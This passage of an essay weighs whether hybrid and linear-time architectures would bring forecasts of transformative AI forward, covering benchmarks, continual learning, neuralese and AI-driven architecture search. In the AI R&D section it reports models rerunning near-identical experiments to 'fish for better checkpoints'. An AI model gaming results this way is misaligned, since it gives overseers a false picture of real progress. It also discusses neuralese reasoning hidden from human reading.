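| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
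| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 | 13.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 14.0 |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 | 67.3 | 86.6 | 66.7 | 71.3 | 64.9 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 46.2 | 70.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 67.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 82.7 | 88.0 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 83.4 |

K3 came first on SWE-Marathon although it trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in general ability. If its linear-time layers lost information that long programming tasks require, the loss should have lowered its score on this benchmark. However, the result does not establish that these layers give K3 an advantage. K3 leads Opus 4.8 by two points, and Opus 4.8 beat the generally stronger Fable 5. OpenAI's score rose by 25 points between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Such large differences between one company's models probably reflect changes in training or in how the evaluators ran the test, although the companies with closed models may also have changed their architectures.

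Moonshot AI also gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up four pieces of low-level chip software. It reports that K3 did about as well as Fable 5 and much better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The 24 hours are machine time, so they do not correspond to a 24-hour horizon. The company also chose the tasks, and two of the designs to be optimised, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, were its own. Still, K3, a hybrid, kept making useful progress over a very long session.

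A model can be very good at long-context retrieval and still fail most agent tasks. SubQ, which uses sparse attention and so keeps its cache, scores near-perfectly at finding a hidden fact, but that is a small part of what office work requires. It completed only 13% of the finance tasks in AutomationBench, a test of office agents. GPT-5.5 completed 18% and Opus 4.8 completed 16%, with much shorter context windows. SubQ did beat Claude Sonnet 4.6, which completed 8%, so its changed attention did not stop it from working as an agent.

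None of these comparisons holds training constant. The closest controlled experiment, Olmo Hybrid, compares a hybrid model with Olmo 3 on knowledge, mathematics and recall, but not on long agent tasks. METR's measurements up to May 2026 include several open-weight transformers, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3, but no hybrid with a published design.

A laboratory could answer much of this question by converting part of a trained transformer's attention to linear-time layers, giving the original and converted models the same further training as agents, and testing each with and without summaries. It would need many tasks and repeated attempts to detect a moderate effect. A 20% longer time horizon would move a forecast about a month earlier, but METR cautions against drawing conclusions from a difference of that size between two models.

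## Would a shift change when transformative AI is expected?

The current shift from transformers to hybrids would probably bring forecast dates forward by no more than a few months. To move them by a year or so, a new architecture would need something that linear-time models have not yet demonstrated, such as a better scaling exponent or a memory that lasts from one job to the next. Some researchers and forecasters expect architecture to matter more, arguing that transformers will stop improving, that current models cannot learn on the job, that hidden reasoning would make models much more capable, or that AI systems will soon design better models themselves.

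### Will transformers stop improving?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, both doubt that large language models can lead to general intelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, LeCun thinks another form of deep learning may reach it first, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the field was moving from the "age of scaling" to the "age of research", and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

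If those who think language models are a dead end are right, forecasts that extend present trends give dates that are too early. A switch to linear-time layers would reduce the compute that a model's memory needs, but it would not meet their objections. Kimi K3, for example, still learns by predicting the next token, as transformers do, and a quarter of its layers use full attention.

So far, the alternatives have scaled less well than the transformer. According to Interconnects, the first wave, around December 2023, faded partly because the models did worse when developers made them larger. Language models as a whole have kept improving. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, lists METR's time horizons in *Automating AI Research* as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours continues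 the rise. These figures are evidence against a limit on progress for language models in general, but weaker evidence about full attention, because some of the latest closed models may be hybrids.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that even if AI does need a new paradigm, it could arrive soon. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If the latest breakthrough of a given size is t years old, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next one is

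t / (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. These odds are very rough because the rule ignores what researchers are working on. They are also not specific to linear-time models. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chatbots and step-by-step reasoning, but neither Mamba nor linear attention.

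Alexander adds that a new paradigm would spread faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and the computers needed for that now exist. He therefore recommends extrapolating the progress of language models even if something else eventually replaces them. This extrapolation works only if a usable replacement is ready when progress slows. If finding one took several years, the trend would pause and transformative AI would arrive that much later than forecast.

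### Learning on the job

In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel gave a more specific reason to expect a delay. He argued that AI's main weakness is a lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving through experience after training ends. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to use language models for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and he rated their work 5 out of 10. A human editor would have improved with feedback, but the models picked up some of his preferences during a session and lost them when it ended. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each new student written notes on the last student's mistakes.

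Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. He later wrote on Dwarkesh Podcast that companies would probably release early versions of continual learning within about a year, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also identifies memory as a bottleneck. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got zero for storing long-term memories. The paper calls long context windows an inefficient workaround that fails for tasks requiring days or weeks of accumulated context.

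Linear-time models look promising here because a delta-rule layer in effect trains its state as it processes text. Test-time training layers, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2024, extend this idea by replacing the table of numbers with a small model, such as a two-layer neural network, and training it on the text as it arrives. Titans, a design from Google researchers, stores more when a token is surprising and gradually clears old content. In both designs, the memory normally starts from the same initial values for each new text, so what it learns from one text does not carry over to the next.

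Researchers also use test-time training to solve individual problems. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a January 2026 method that kept training a language model while it worked on a piece of chip software used in AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. The model's version was more than 15% better than the best human one. This is good evidence that a model can learn during a task, but the aim was to find a strong solution to one problem, not to build up experience across many tasks.

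A company could keep a linear-time model's state between sessions. An agent that reads 5 million tokens every working day for six months would read about 600 million in total. In the 70-billion-parameter example, a full-attention cache would then take about 197 terabytes, and a three-to-one hybrid's would take 49 terabytes. A purely linear-time model's state would still take 0.17 gigabytes, so the company could save it each evening and load it the next morning.

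The harder problem is that such a small state might not retain what the agent needs. Olmo Hybrid, which has 7 billion parameters, has a state of about 13 million numbers. At the recall rate that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, its linear-time layers could together hold at most about 360,000 simple pairs, or one for every 1,700 tokens the agent had read. That might be enough to remember a colleague's preferences, but the state must also hold the current day's work, and every new token changes it. To learn what to keep for months, a model would have to train on individual texts hundreds of millions of tokens long, which no developer has reported doing.

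Changing the model's parameters offers more room. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a small set of parameters that the system keeps adjusting as it gains experience, which would work with either a transformer or a hybrid. However, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that repeated fine-tuning takes a lot of computation, can destroy the model's general abilities, and offers no reliable way to undo mistakes. It proposes leaving the model unchanged and improving its external memory. The paper appeared three months after Kimi K3 and concludes that current agents still cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments, so adding recurrent layers to a leading model has not solved the problem.

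Two people who replied to Patel's essay disagreed about how much this should delay transformative AI. One had contributed to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. This contributor gave a 50% chance of continual learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because AI programmers would have sped up the research by then. The other, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, shared Patel's rough date of 2032 for dramatic change but expected AI research to be fully automated before AI learns as efficiently as the best human learners. He thought models already learn from feedback as people do, but need more examples and judge their own work less reliably.

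How much a durable memory would matter depends on which view is right. If continual learning has to come first, as Patel thinks, an architecture that provided it in 2027 could bring his date forward by up to five years. If AI can automate research without it, the same architecture would change the date much less. Patel also expects today's workaround, text summaries, to be most brittle outside software engineering, so better memory might help an AI video editor more than an AI programmer.

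### Thinking without text

*AI 2027* includes a different kind of recurrence. In March 2027 of the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain develops "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets its models reason for a long time without writing their thoughts as text. OpenBrain uses this and another breakthrough to build a superhuman programmer, and 200,000 copies of it make the company's algorithmic progress four times as fast.

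In an 80-layer transformer, information passes upward through at most 80 layers before the model outputs a token. Later tokens can use what each layer computed for earlier ones, but only the output token carries a result from the last layer back to the first. To continue a longer calculation, the model has to output an intermediate result as tokens and take them back as input. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits. The 70-billion-parameter example passes 8,192 numbers between layers, which at 16 bits each is about 131,000 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. Neuralese would send all 8,192 numbers back to the first layers.

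A linear-time layer passes its state forward to the same layer at the next token, so what layer 10 stores never returns to layer 1. The model still has to write a readable token before the whole network can do further work on its last result. The state can contain information that people cannot easily read, but so can a transformer's KV cache. Some delta-rule layers can track changes that transformers probably cannot, but they do not remove the need to write a token between passes.

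The two kinds of recurrence also have opposite effects on training. Linear-time layers can process many positions of a training text at once. Neuralese would prevent this because the model would have to pass each token through every layer before starting the next, so a training text of 4,096 tokens would require 4,096 passes in sequence. *AI 2027* suggests that this inefficiency may be why the leading companies had not adopted neuralese, and forecasts that the trade-off will look much better by April 2027, as post-training makes up a larger share of total training.

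*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* accepts that neuralese is more powerful than written reasoning in the limit, but points out that nobody has made it work at scale despite considerable effort. Hybrids do little to change this, because their success shows that recurrence is practical when training can still run in parallel, which neuralese does not allow.

Neuralese was also less important to the forecast in *AI 2027* than to its story. *AI 2027* based its date for a superhuman programmer on METR's time horizons and on estimates of the gap between METR's tasks and real work. It says the first AIs to automate AI research may still think mostly in honest English. Without neuralese, the scenario would need another explanation for the fast progress of 2027, but the trend behind the date would be the same.

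### Can AI systems find a better architecture?

The scenario also assumes that AI agents will make major algorithmic discoveries. Linear attention is a good area for testing this assumption, because an agent can write a new layer in a few hundred lines of code, train a small model and measure the loss.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, ASI-Arch, that proposed, coded and tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters each. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The team retested about 150 at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as better than earlier designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters, and the best averaged 52.01 over 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba-2.

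A one-point lead may be mostly noise. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 50.46, below the DeltaNet it was designed to improve, although it has done better in larger experiments. Extra computation may also account for part of the gain, because the system accepted designs that took up to twice as long to train as DeltaNet. About half of the system's ideas came from a database of human papers.

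The next generation of agents searched more efficiently and under stricter rules. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering, and allowed them 80 rounds of research in total. In each round, one agent proposed a change to Gated DeltaNet-2, two others reviewed it, and another wrote the code. The scheduler favoured agents whose ideas had recently worked but also selected those it had tried less. New designs could take at most 1.2 times as long per training step, and those that needed more computation per token had to train on fewer tokens.

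The best result, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a single running vector to the usual table of keys and values. This vector contributes to the output regardless of the query. At 1.3 billion parameters, the layer beat Gated DeltaNet-2 at language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval. Liu and colleagues compared it with other linear-time designs, so these results do not show that it matches full attention, particularly on recall. They also found that the search stalled early without the different backgrounds.

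Some searches don't need AI researchers. *DASH* (2026) describes an automatic method that takes minutes on one chip to decide which kind of attention each layer of a hybrid should use. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its hybrids retrieved information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron hybrids. Choosing a layout is a much narrower problem than inventing a layer, but methods like this make it cheaper for developers to convert their existing models.

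AI systems do worse when they have to make a larger discovery. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment in which two models had to invent a post-training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 said it did "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Another model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, but it appeared to remember the paper.

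The experiment covered one training method and no architectures, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. Still, the contrast with the layer searches fits a wider pattern. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, and that in much AI research it is not. Anthropic made a similar distinction in June, saying that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

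Architecture search also has a problem with scale. Josephson divides algorithmic advances into those that help at any size and those that help only with a lot of compute. Three advances of the first kind together gave his team a 3.5-fold gain in a small model. The transformer, an advance of the second kind, gave a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and he estimates that such advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. A search that rejects weak designs at 20 million parameters could easily discard the next such advance. Tom Davidson, a researcher Josephson quotes, replies that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. Leading companies can also afford "small" experiments on hundreds of chips, which would let their AI researchers look for advances that academic searches would miss.

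AI-driven search therefore makes steady improvements to linear-time layers more likely, and a new exponent somewhat more likely. But forecasts such as *AI 2027* already assume that AI will speed up algorithmic progress. Adding a separate speedup for architectures that AI discovers would count the same acceleration twice.

### Three scenarios

A simple model shows how much different shifts could move the date. If a milestone requires 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the milestone is 3.4 years away. The table shows how that date changes if the shift happens now.

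| Scenario | Change in the model | Years to milestone | Months sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | none | 3.4 | 0 |
| Hybrids spread | effective compute rises 1.16- to 1.8-fold | 3.2–3.3 | 0.7–2.6 |
| Purely linear models match hybrids on recall | long outputs in training become cheaper | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| A new architecture has a better exponent | yearly growth rises from 15-fold to 43-fold | 2.4 | 11 |
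| A new architecture has durable memory | the milestone needs a tenth of the compute | 2.6 | 10 |

The spread of hybrids is the most likely scenario, since it is already happening. It shifts the expected date of transformative AI less than many revisions forecasters make for other reasons, such as Kokotajlo's update in early 2026, which moved his median by more than a year. The effect could be zero if the leading closed models already use recurrent layers.

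If purely linear models matched hybrids on recall, the main change would be in how computation grows with context length. An agent that kept six months of work, or 600 million tokens, in context would need about 1,400 times as much computation per token with a hybrid as with a purely linear model. But agents now summarise their work, so the immediate saving would be much smaller. The table's figure of 1.8 months is based on a developer that spends half its training budget on long outputs and switches from a transformer that summarises every 200,000 tokens. A developer that already used a summarising hybrid would gain less than a month. Dates would move further only if keeping the whole record made agents much more capable, which nobody has shown.

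The last two rows describe an architecture that differs fundamentally from earlier ones, and their numbers are illustrative. The growth rate assumes an improvement in the exponent as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers, and the tenfold reduction for durable memory is a guess. Patel would expect memory to have a larger effect, and Greenblatt would probably expect a smaller one. By Alexander's rule, the chance of an invention as important as the transformer in the next year is about 10%, and such an invention might improve neither memory nor the exponent.

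A new architecture may also come too late to affect the earliest forecasts. Moonshot AI took about nine months to go from Kimi Linear, which had 48 billion parameters, to Kimi K3. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right and other companies need as long as Moonshot AI did, a new architecture would have to be working in medium-sized models by early 2027 to affect that date.

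### Which forecasts need changing by hand?

A forecast that extends METR's time horizons will adjust to a new architecture without a separate term for it, because the measurements include gains from past design changes and will include gains from later ones. Forecasts based on AI companies' revenue, or on how much AI speeds up programmers, adjust in the same way.

The adjustment comes late, however. METR (2026) points out in a July note that capability trends lag, because they show an acceleration only once a finished model has the new abilities. A 1.8-fold gain in effective compute would raise the time horizon about 1.65-fold, if horizons keep pace with effective compute. METR's usual error for a single model is a factor of two, so a forecaster could not detect the gain from one result. If the exponent improved by the amount in the table, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 2.6,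 and the new trend would take about nine months to get a factor of two ahead of the old one.

Forecasters would have to adjust compute-based forecasts, such as Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, by hand. If linear-time models reduce compute by a constant factor, a forecaster can enter the saving as a one-time multiplier, after removing any part that the assumed rate of algorithmic progress already covers. If they improve the scaling exponent, the forecaster needs a new scaling law, because one fitted to transformers would give the wrong loss for every future compute budget. Durable memory would change how much effective compute a milestone requires, and forecasters could not determine the size of that change from loss on ordinary text.

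Lifland and Kokotajlo's model derives part of its compute requirement from time horizons. If a hybrid raises the measured horizon, refitting the model may already make the requirement appear closer to being met. A forecaster who also adds a multiplier for the hybrid's training efficiency would count part of the same gain twice.
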